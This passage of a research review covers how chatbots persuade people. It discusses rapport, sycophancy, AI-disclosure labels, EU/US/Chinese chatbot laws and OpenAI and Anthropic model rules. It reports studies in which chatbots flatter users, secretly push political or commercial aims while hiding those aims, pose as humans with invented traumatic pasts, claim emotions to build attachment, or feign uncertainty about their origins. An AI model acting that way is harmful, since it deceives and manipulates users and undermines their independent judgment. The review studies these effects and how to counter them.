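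Attitudes changed most when Yuu had chatted with the participant and then accepted the advice, and less when Yuu chatted but never accepted it. Rapport with a chatbot may therefore help whichever side that chatbot takes. The study can't show whether friendliness strengthened the effect of Yuu's resistance, because it had no group in which Yuu stayed unconvinced without chatting first. It also didn't test whether a persuader gains by building rapport itself, because the chatbot that did the persuading took no part in the small talk.

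In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade participants about immigration under instructions to show compassion and "build rapport through vulnerability". Its effect didn't differ significantly from that of a human persuasion method, either immediately (p = .601) or five weeks later (p = .758). The experiment had 5,198 participants but no chatbot without the rapport, so the effect of vulnerability is unknown. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) examined the emotional content of models' messages and found no significant effect on persuasion.

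### Where a sincere manner might still matter

In single conversations about public questions, a chatbot evidently doesn't need a warm or confiding style to persuade. It is less clear whether it needs to seem sincere, because a plain style can seem sincere too. In the flood-barrier study, the plain assistant had the highest average honesty rating, and people who thought an assistant was honest moved further from the experts' view. A better test would keep the arguments the same, make one version seem insincere, and measure how sincere people found each version and whether they changed their minds.

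Sincerity could matter more when there are few facts to argue with. If a chatbot says a method helped it recover from an eating disorder, how persuasive the advice is depends on whether the user believes the story. In personal conflicts, though, Cheng and colleagues found no advantage for a friendly tone.

Long relationships are the other likely exception, because attachment takes time to develop. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied 2,028 UK adults who talked to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed emotions and experiences, and confided more as time went on.

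In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, relationship-seeking raised people's sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, by 6.0 points, and this difference grew. It also raised self-reported reliance, which included acting on the model's advice, by 2.7 points. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

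The topic affected reliance more than the style did. People who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, and the gap widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. These figures measure attachment and reliance, so they don't show that an attached user is easier to persuade.

Long exposure can also make people more resistant. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, models became less persuasive as the experiment went on, while human persuaders did not. People grew less willing to follow models that misled them, but not models that told the truth. The eight-week trial of secret persuasion found little effect, but the assistant mentioned basic income in only 11% of the conversations that offered an opening (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect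 on political views*). That trial tested whether an assistant with a hidden aim could persuade people over time, not whether people are more easily persuaded by a chatbot they have grown fond of. Researchers could test this by having the different chatbot versions from Kirk and colleagues' study make the same argument on the first day and again after a month.

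## Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Lawmakers have often responded to human-like chatbots by requiring companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. In most experiments, this notice made little difference to how much the AI persuaded people. Telling people that a chatbot had instructions to change their minds worked better, roughly halving its effect in one large experiment, but the main chatbot laws don't require this.

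### Four disclosures and the mistakes they could correct

A notice can correct a mistake only if the user is making it.

| What the notice discloses | Mistake it could correct |
|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | Believing that a person is writing, with a person's experiences and something to lose |
| The AI can be wrong | Accepting an answer unchecked because it sounds sure |
| The AI adapts to the user | Taking its agreement for an independent opinion |
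| Someone pays for or directs the AI | Taking its recommendation for disinterested advice |

Readers of the secret AI accounts on Reddit would have learned something important from an AI label, because some of those accounts posed as people with traumatic pasts. Someone who opens ChatGPT every morning already knows it is an AI, so they would learn nothing from the label.

### A general warning about errors

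Researchers in Germany tested a warning about unreliable data in October 2023. They asked 508 people to imagine a friend who wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then showed them a ready-made exchange between a user and a chatbot called ChatAI. Half also read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality.

The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot (p = .114) or how credible they found its information (p = .152). It made ChatAI seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Many participants had apparently not taken in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a question about what they had read. Excluding those who failed did not produce a significant effect either.

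ChatAI's information was correct, so lower trust would not have been an improvement. The researchers would have needed to include errors to find out whether a disclaimer helps people reject them. A blanket disclaimer, like a hedge on every answer, also can't show people which answers to check.

In a second experiment, 1,059 people read the same sunscreen advice, attributed either to ChatAI or to a human scientist. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7, against 5.11 for ChatAI) and more objective. The researchers had expected people to trust the chatbot more, because machines can seem free of personal bias. The stated source can therefore affect ratings, but the researchers didn't measure whether it affected what people believed about sunscreen.

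### Does an AI label weaken persuasion?

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured changes in opinion in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed each of 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

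On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, with a 95% interval from −1.73 to 1.96). Messages with the AI label raised support by 1.04 points less than those with the human label, but this difference was not significant.

This result can't be due to readers already knowing that an AI wrote the messages. Without a label, only 31% of people thought an AI had written the message, and 39% thought a person had. The AI label was therefore new information for many readers, and 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. A more likely explanation is that the messages relied on evidence, which readers can find convincing whoever wrote it. Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label could matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals.

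In live conversations, people often know they are talking to an AI even without a label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that was campaigning for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with an AI notice before the chat and a banner throughout. The experiment was large enough to rule out a labeling effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

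Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the one without a label, said that they had been talking to a chatbot. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group also remembered seeing a label, although they had not been shown one.

Two experiments on false beliefs had conflicting results on whether it matters if people think an argument comes from an AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue against a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief that each participant held. The 955 participants changed their minds about as much when the researchers called the chatbot an "expert" as when they called it an AI. The test was imperfect because only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, while 21% suspected an AI.

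Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points when people thought they were debating an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a person. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants rated the supposed person as more neutral, which may help explain the result.

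The size of the difference is less certain, because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. The remaining participants may have been more trusting than the AI group, which had no reason for the same exclusion. The researchers found no difference between the excluded and remaining participants in initial belief, age or education, but these checks don't measure how trusting they were. Ballot and colleagues suggest that health is a more personal subject than most conspiracy theories and that people have become warier of AI.

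If this result holds up, an AI label has a drawback. The chatbot was arguing against false beliefs, and it changed people's minds less when they knew it was an AI. Weakening a chatbot's influence is useful when it misleads people, but a label would also make its corrections less persuasive.

### What a label does to authenticity

Labelling a source as an AI can make people think less of it without making them reject its advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people rated a source as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but did not change their opinion of the advice or their intention to use it. The survey also describes people judging arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI. People can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion, so these ratings can't replace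 measuring opinions before and after.

Labels have a clearer effect on perceived authenticity when a person presents the text as their own. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a social media post or a work email in which someone called JT supported remote work. They then told participants how JT had produced it. The table gives average ratings out of 7.

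| Stated author | Authenticity, post | Authenticity, email | Trustworthiness, post | Trustworthiness, email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.75 | 5.59 | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| JT with AI help | 5.20 | 5.39 | 4.80 | 5.38 |
| AI alone | 4.36 | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.11 |

One authenticity question was whether the text suggested that JT stood by what they believed. Participants in the "AI alone" groups had just read that JT gave the AI no help or oversight, so they had good reason to doubt that the opinion was JT's. When JT had only used AI to help with an email, trustworthiness was not significantly lower than when JT had written it alone.

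No person claims a chatbot's reply as their own, so an AI label can't reveal that its supposed author didn't write it. This may be why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label did not make their chatbot seem colder or more manipulative.

Sahebi and colleagues also describe a "disclosure paradox". Participants thought it was important for writers to disclose AI help (5.40 out of 7), but people who learned that AI had been involved generally gave lower ratings. Writers who disclose AI help can therefore lose trust that they would have kept by hiding it. People also seem to underestimate this effect. When asked how they would react to a disclosure of AI help, they answered 4.17 on average, where 4 meant no change.

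### Warning people about agreement

Sun and Wang recommended telling users when a chatbot adapts to their opinions. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested a similar warning with 2,610 people. Each participant talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot had instructions to treat the participant's behaviour as justified.

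Some participants saw no banner. Others saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI, but this had no detectable effect. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest added that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The table shows the effects of these two warnings relative to no banner, in standard deviations.

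| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning with harms added |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Wish to return | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The change in how right people felt was almost as large as the change in performance trust, although only the change in trust was significant. The researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting, and the intervals for feeling in the right extend to −0.19 and −0.20. The warnings could therefore have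 had a small but useful effect on how people judged themselves, though the experiment makes a large benefit unlikely.

The warnings did not reduce people's feeling that the chatbot understood and cared for them, which may be one reason its approval still influenced them. The warnings were also general, so people may not have applied them to their own quarrel.

In principle, knowing about sycophancy should make agreement less convincing. In the earlier example, a "yes" from a chatbot that confirmed 90% of right guesses and 10% of wrong ones raised a guess's chance of being right from 40% to 86%. Now suppose the user thinks there is an even chance that the chatbot simply agrees with everyone. The probability of a "yes" is then 0.95 for a right guess and 0.55 for a wrong one, so the chance that the guess is right rises only to:

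(0.4 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.55) ≈ 54%.

If the user takes "may agree" to mean only a 10% chance of constant agreement, the answer is about 76%. The benefit of a warning therefore depends partly on how high a probability people take "may" to mean.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who updated their beliefs about both the fact under discussion and the chatbot's sycophancy throughout a conversation. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely than others to spiral into a false belief, because they could notice that its answers followed their own messages. Sycophancy still made such spirals more common among these informed users. Real people rarely keep such careful track, but they can test a chatbot by presenting the opposite view and seeing whether it agrees with that too.

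### Disclosing who directs the chatbot

Another group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw both the AI label and a notice that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. The notice named the policy the chatbot would support and quoted the instructions, including an order not to reveal its aim. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other groups.

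These participants reported looking harder for flaws in the arguments and thinking of more objections. They also rated the chatbot 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, found the conversation more manipulative and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, but they were not significantly angrier.

It is unclear which part of the notice caused the effect. The order to conceal the aim may have alarmed people more than the aim itself. Participants also had to keep the notice open for at least ten seconds. Every group knew that the chatbot represented a campaign, so the sponsor's existence was not new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect could fade as people get used to such notices, and that a dishonest company could misstate its chatbot's purpose. They therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

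An experiment by Costello and colleagues may not conflict with this result, although it found no significant effect from telling people that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 9.1 points with this notice and by 10.9 in the ordinary conversation. The interval for the difference runs from about 6.1 points less persuasion with the notice to 2.5 points more, so the notice could have halved the effect here too.

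A notice could also disclose political bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then argued for the view most economists hold. Before the chat, some participants read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also showed a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

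The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.20 without a warning. People who received this warning wrote more and argued more. By one measure they scrutinised the chatbot more closely, yet more of them kept a mistaken belief, so suspicion of a source does not by itself help people tell its good arguments from its bad ones.

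The other experiments on disclosing a chatbot's aims have the same problem. They measured how far people moved towards the chatbot's position, but did not compare acceptance of its true claims with acceptance of its false ones. A notice that lowers acceptance of both equally would reduce persuasion without widening the acceptance gap.

Disclosure had less effect in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of the e-books on offer as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one to receive.

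| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in detecting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

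The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but the drop was not statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, the true effect could range from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The detection scores are low partly because people who noticed no promotion counted as zero.

The effect may have been weak because a reader can know a book is sponsored and still want it. A "Sponsored" label also reveals less than the political chatbot's notice, which quoted the chatbot's instructions. When the researchers later revealed the full setup, the share of people who preferred their book to a $1 bonus fell by about 5 percentage points. The fall was just as large among those who had seen the labels, so the labels had apparently omitted something important.

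*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* argues that a company that wants to persuade people substantially must do so openly, which is easier to regulate. This is plausible for a political subject that seldom comes up, but the subtle chatbot also shows a limit to the argument. People who ask for a recommendation have already raised the subject, so a company can influence their choice without changing the subject.

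### What the law requires

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that it requires companies to design chatbots so that people know from the start that they are interacting with an AI. The duty applies to both free and paid chatbots, including those offered in the EU by companies based elsewhere. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

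The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, giving companies more time to add machine-readable marks to text, images, audio or video generated by older systems. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the delay does not apply to the duty to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot.

California and New York have laws aimed at companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and New York's law in November 2025. Both exclude ordinary customer-service bots.

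| | EU, Article 50(1) | California, SB 243 | New York, AI companion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | Operators of companion chatbots | Operators of AI companions |
| What users must learn | That they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | That the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person could be misled; known minors must always learn that it is an AI | That they are not communicating with a human |
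| Reminders | None specified | For known minors, at least every three hours of continuing use, with advice to take a break | At the start, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours of continuing use |
| Other duties | A separate article bans harmful manipulation | A protocol for suicidal users; limits on sexual content for minors | A protocol for users at risk of suicide or self-harm |
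| Enforcement | Public authorities; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Lawsuits by injured users, for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The state attorney general; penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

The EU authorities include national market regulators and, for systems it supervises, the Commission's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a New York bill, S9051B, that would ban companion features considered unsafe for minors.

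China's rules on human-like AI services, as first drafted in December 2025, went further. They covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public. Providers had to tell users that they were dealing with an AI, and repeat this when users logged in again or showed signs of dependence. After two hours of continuous use, a pop-up had to suggest a break. The draft also required staff to take over when a user threatened suicide, and guardians to consent before children could use emotional companions. Regulators could order a provider to correct violations or suspend a service.

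The EU's exception for obvious cases fits the experimental evidence quite well. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, almost everyone recognised the chatbot without help, so a notice would have told them little. A notice is more useful when an AI phones someone in a natural voice or joins a forum under a person's name.

None of the chatbot rules in the table requires a company to reveal that it has told a chatbot to change users' minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose borrowing from the EU's regulation on political advertising, which does not cover chatbots but requires advertisers to identify political adverts and name their sponsors. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose and instructions would address the mistake that the identity label did not correct in their experiment, but regulators would need to see the real instructions to check the disclosure.

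### Reminders during long use

The case for repeated reminders is that people can know something at the start of a conversation and lose sight of it later. For example, some women who used the eating-disorder chatbot came to treat its story of recovery as real despite the researchers' explanation at the start. A well-timed notice might correct this mistake, particularly if it addressed the story directly: "This chatbot has never had an eating disorder."

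A standard notice every three hours would often miss that moment. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, signs of attachment grew from chats of only five to ten minutes a day. Someone who used a companion app this way would never reach the three-hour notice. They would see New York's notice at the start of each day's conversation, but might grow so used to it that they ignored it.

Reminders could also hurt isolated people. A user whose only regular company is a chatbot probably knows that it isn't human. A reminder could make them feel ashamed or more alone, without giving them anyone else to talk to. If they then stopped using the chatbot, they might lose a source of comfort before finding another. But the reminder might reassure other users, such as the man who told Cao and colleagues that he confided in a chatbot because a program couldn't embarrass him.

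The experiments on labels can't settle this objection, because they measured opinions and trust after brief conversations, not loneliness. A better trial would recruit people who already rely on a companion chatbot and randomly assign some to receive reminders for several weeks that it isn't human. Researchers could record whether users felt lonelier, whether they spent more time with other people, and whether they still believed the chatbot's stories about itself. They could also test a reminder that suggests contacting a particular friend, since learning that a chatbot isn't human doesn't give a lonely person someone else to talk to.

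## Rules for how chatbots speak and what interfaces show

Developers can go beyond labeling a chatbot as an AI and change what it says, through training and written rules. Designers can change what users see or do while using it. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to flatter people or tell white lies. They differ more on what models should say about feelings, and on what a business that builds on a model may tell it to pretend. Among the design measures, changing what a chatbot tells people is better supported by evidence than changing only how it sounds, but people tend to like the result less.

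### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave and gives sample replies marked as compliant or as violations. The October 2025 edition contains detailed rules on flattery and feelings. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise updates from December 2025 and August 2026, which dealt largely with teenagers, and mention no change to those rules for adults. In *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026), Askell and Carlsmith rely less on rules and more on explaining the reasons for good behaviour.

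| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Keep the facts the same however the user phrases the question; offer constructive criticism | No empty validation and no white lies |
| Feelings | Don't pretend to have them; make no confident claim for or against consciousness | Create no false impression of itself; the company is unsure whether Claude is conscious |
| Manner | By default, a colleague, not a close friend | A knowledgeable friend who speaks frankly |
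| Persuasion | No agenda of its own, but it may argue a side on request | Only evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant |
| Dependence | Nothing that encourages isolation or emotional reliance | Only reliance that the person would endorse on reflection |

Both companies allow a pleasant tone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku. The approved reply praises the poem at length and then mentions that it doesn't follow the traditional syllable pattern, while the rejected reply gives only the praise. This fits the experiment by Sun and Wang, in which a friendly chatbot that kept its position did well.

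Anthropic's harder example is a person whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude can point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner didn't have at the time, but it should not simply answer that nothing could have been done. Askell and Carlsmith also forbid selective emphasis that creates a false impression, and a grieving owner might take the comforting reply to mean that nothing could have been done. Whether the reply misleads depends on what the owner believes afterwards, which a rule about wording can't fully control.

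OpenAI also ranks its rules by who may override them. A developer who builds a product on the model, such as a companion chatbot, can explicitly set aside the rule against flattery, but no one can override the rule against encouraging users to isolate themselves.

The two companies set different limits on pretence. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has named its chatbot Fred and doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks directly, the chatbot replies, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI marks this as compliant but warns that misleading people may break its usage policies. The reply sounds candid, but its doubt is false because the developer's instructions contain the answer.

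Anthropic's equivalent is "Aria from TechCorp", a character that runs on Claude. Claude may decline to confirm or deny what Aria is built on, but it must never directly deny being Claude, or claim to be human when someone sincerely asks. Users who get no answer know that information is missing and can ask elsewhere, but they would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing if Claude said "I'm not sure".

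Developers can also give a model opinions. OpenAI approves of a reply that argues flatly against affirmative action on a developer's instructions, and acknowledges that the user may not know about them. The rule against a model having its own agenda therefore doesn't protect users from the developer's agenda. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people such instructions roughly halved the chatbot's effect on their opinions.

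### May a model speak of feelings?

OpenAI tells its models not to pretend to have feelings, but it doesn't want them to keep denying feelings either. In one example, a user who feels a bit sad asks how the model is doing. OpenAI rejects a reply about cosmic rays getting the model down, because the model would be pretending to have feelings. It also rejects the reply that a language model has no feelings, because that is neither natural nor empathetic. In the approved reply, the model says it is "chugging along as always" and asks about the user.

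Other approved replies come closer to claiming a feeling. If a user calls the model their favourite AI, OpenAI wants it to answer that this "means a lot" and that it looks forward to many more conversations. Most people would take this as ordinary politeness, but someone who has grown attached to the chatbot could take it as affection.

In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang, who was then leading OpenAI's work on model behaviour, separates whether a model is conscious from how conscious it seems. There is no agreed test for consciousness, but how conscious a model seems depends heavily on training choices, such as which examples and tone developers reward, and researchers can study its effects on people. Jang wants ChatGPT to be warm without implying an inner life. Giving it a backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death "would invite unhealthy dependence and confusion".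 But constant reminders that it has no feelings would be tiresome, and people who thank ChatGPT are often just being polite.

OpenAI is stricter with teenagers. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, the model should not call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings or sentience. The reply to the user with a favourite AI would probably break this rule, because saying that a compliment means a lot suggests a feeling without quite claiming one.

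One argument against having chatbots flatly deny being conscious is that nobody knows whether the denial would be true. In a forum post, Diacoumis welcomed OpenAI's decision to have models express uncertainty about consciousness, because the evidence doesn't settle the matter. He added that if an AI were conscious, training it always to deny its experience would have "pretty severe ethical implications", and that truthfulness probably matters for keeping AI systems aligned with human aims. Developers can train a model to deny consciousness as easily as to claim it, so neither answer is good evidence of whether the model is conscious.

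Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts, so the statement "nothing in me corresponds to sadness" would be wrong, but "I'm sad to hear that" would claim a feeling that nobody has established. Askell and Carlsmith require Claude to convey no more confidence than it has and to create no false impression of itself. Given Anthropic's stated uncertainty about consciousness, those rules count against Claude confidently claiming or denying that it has feelings.

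In most conversations, the two concerns don't conflict. A chatbot can leave out "I'm heartbroken for you" without adding that it feels nothing. It can tell a bereaved user that grief often lasts longer than other people expect, which is useful whatever the chatbot feels. The difficulty comes when someone sincerely asks whether it has feelings. Anthropic and OpenAI both favour admitting uncertainty, although Jang acknowledged that OpenAI's models often just answered "no".

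Admitting uncertainty could also mislead, depending on the wording. OpenAI's sample answer to "Are you conscious?" includes the phrase "I'm quite uncertain", which could make a reader imagine someone wondering about their own mind. "Researchers disagree about whether systems like this one could be conscious" gives much the same information without suggesting this. An experiment could show people each wording, as well as a plain yes and a plain no, and then ask what they believed about the chatbot. It should include people who already use a companion chatbot, since they have the most reason to read an uncertain answer as a yes.

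Some users object to this kind of control altogether. One reader replied to Jang that if the model is just code, OpenAI should let it run as designed, and that adults in such relationships aren't confused about them. The point about confusion deserves weight, because many people do know they are talking to a machine. But the reader also assumes that a model has a natural way of speaking that OpenAI could leave alone. Training already shapes how the model speaks, so OpenAI has to choose some manner even if it writes no rule.

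### Invented lives and role-play

A chatbot's claims about a made-up past are easier to judge than its claims about feelings, because the claims about the past are false. The remaining question is whether the user knows that. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both speaker and listener know do not express the speaker's own view. If a user asks Claude to play a retired sea captain, its stories about storms are performative, so they are not lies.

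That shared understanding can break down. Some users of the eating-disorder chatbot RecoveryTeller knew that its recovery story was simulated but later came to believe it. The story then affected them as a sincere claim would, although nobody had changed the instructions. Requiring consent only at the beginning would not prevent this. A better rule would require the chatbot to step out of character when a user relies on its invented past, as one woman did when she asked whether it had also had suicidal thoughts.

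### Taking out the wording that implies feelings

Seitz's experiments suggest that a chatbot that doesn't claim to have feelings would seem somewhat less warm but be trusted just as much, at least in a scripted medical chat. Many of OpenAI's approved replies begin with some form of "I'm really sorry you're going through this". This is close to one of the sentences that made Seitz's chatbot seem less authentic, but a modern model's reply may not have the same effect if it goes on to address the person's situation.

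Stopping chatbots from claiming emotions would most clearly help by reducing the kind of attachment that people formed to Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking models. Those models also differed in other ways, such as joking more, so removing only the claimed emotions might have a smaller effect.

Plain wording offers little protection against bad advice, since a chatbot's approval influenced participants in Cheng and colleagues' study about as much in a machine-like tone as in a friendly one. Results for Sun and Wang's neutral chatbot that agreed with users, and for the plain assistant in the flood-barrier study, suggest that people could even come to see plain wording as a sign of trustworthiness.

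If careful companies adopted a plain tone first, users might learn to associate it with care, and careless companies could then copy it as easily as they can copy an admission of weakness. A rule about tone therefore needs to be paired with a rule about substance, such as OpenAI's requirement that the facts in an answer stay the same whatever opinion the user expresses.

### Showing when a chatbot has adapted

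Companies could also show users when a chatbot is adjusting to them. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) gives some indirect support for this. In its experiment, 162 US adults chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. The chatbot secretly matched the style of half of them, adjusting its use of small words such as pronouns and articles after every message, and kept its style the same for the rest. Separately, some participants designed a picture for the chatbot, some chose a ready-made one and some had none.

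The matching worked by objective measures, but people were less satisfied with the matching chatbot and found it less personal, with a reported difference of 0.35 standard deviations. They even rated it as less adaptive than the chatbot that never changed (a difference of 0.48). Brandt and Wang attribute this to constant small shifts that made the chatbot seem to lack a steady character. People who designed a picture, however, reported more rapport. Brandt and Wang conclude that designers should prefer personalisation that users can see and control.

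The satisfaction result is a little uncertain. The abstract reports a difference of 0.35 with a p-value of .009, but a simple comparison with about 81 people in each group would give a p-value of about .03. The difference and the p-value may belong to different outcomes, or the analysis may have adjusted for other differences between people. The result would be statistically significant with either p-value.

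The experiment is less informative about whether a notice would help, because no group had a chatbot that openly matched their style to compare with hidden matching. Designing a picture is visible, but it is a different activity from matching style. The experiment also concerned style, and people may welcome a chatbot shifting its opinion even if they dislike it shifting its style. Some of Sun and Wang's participants noticed the chatbot moving towards their view and took it as a compliment to their reasoning.

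A chatbot should change its position when it hears a good argument, so a label reading "this chatbot has changed its position" would not have corrected those participants. An interface could instead test whether the chatbot would have agreed with anyone, by running the question again without the user's opinion and showing both answers side by side. If someone writes that a rent rise is surely illegal and the chatbot agrees, a second answer to "Is this rent rise legal?" would show whether the agreement depended on the user's opinion. This would take extra computing and reading time, so it would suit questions about a tenancy dispute better than questions about which film to watch.

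### Adding a counter-argument

The evidence for counter-arguments is more direct. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, but hardly did so when its instructions made it raise fewer points for the other side. Hearing the other side therefore seems to explain much of this effect, although the instructions may also have changed the conversation in other ways.

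Such rules can make people view a chatbot less favorably. People liked Hall and Hart's challenging chatbot less than the validating one, and trusted Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version less than the unmodified model.

Attaching a counter-argument to every answer would also do harm when the answer is right. If the writer of the museum leaflet asks for 100 dates and 80 of the answers are correct, those 80 would come with counter-arguments too.

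| | Without counter-arguments | With counter-arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Acceptance gap | 20 points | 40 points |
| Mistakes in total | 22 | 24 |

The counter-arguments double the acceptance gap, yet the writer makes two more mistakes, because there are four times as many correct answers to reject. More generally, let a be the share of answers that are correct, x the fall in acceptance of correct answers, and y the fall in acceptance of wrong ones. Mistakes become less common only if

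(1 − a) × y > a × x.

A measure that makes people warier of everything leads them to reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. If 80% of answers are correct, the measure reduces total mistakes only if it raises the rejection rate for wrong answers by more than four times as much as for correct ones. If 95% are correct, the increase has to be more than nineteen times as large. Such measures therefore become harder to justify as models become more accurate. This calculation treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one as equally bad, but for a drug dose a few needless rejections would be worth it.

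OpenAI already tells its models to give weight to opposing views in proportion to their support, and not to invent controversy. For example, a model asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should just say yes. An interface could apply the same principle by offering a counter-argument only on contested questions.

### Asking for the user's view first

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the chatbot's gives them something to compare it with. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment and Carro's study of flattery on factual questions both had every participant do this, so neither can show whether it helped.

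The measure can also backfire with a sycophantic model, which may agree with the user's guess if the interface passes it on. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models, for example, lost more accuracy when users stated a false belief. The interface should therefore hide the guess from the model. The leaflet writer could enter 1928 in a private box, ask the chatbot for the museum's opening date, and see the two dates side by side. If the chatbot answered 1931, the writer would have a reason to look it up. If it also answered 1928, that would be some evidence for the date, because the chatbot couldn't have copied the guess.

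A useful trial would randomly assign people to keep their guess private, share it with the chatbot or make no guess, then compare how many wrong answers each group accepted. Guessing first takes effort, and few people will want to do it before asking a simple question such as how long to boil an egg. Those who have no idea may write anything to get past the box.

### Prompting people to check

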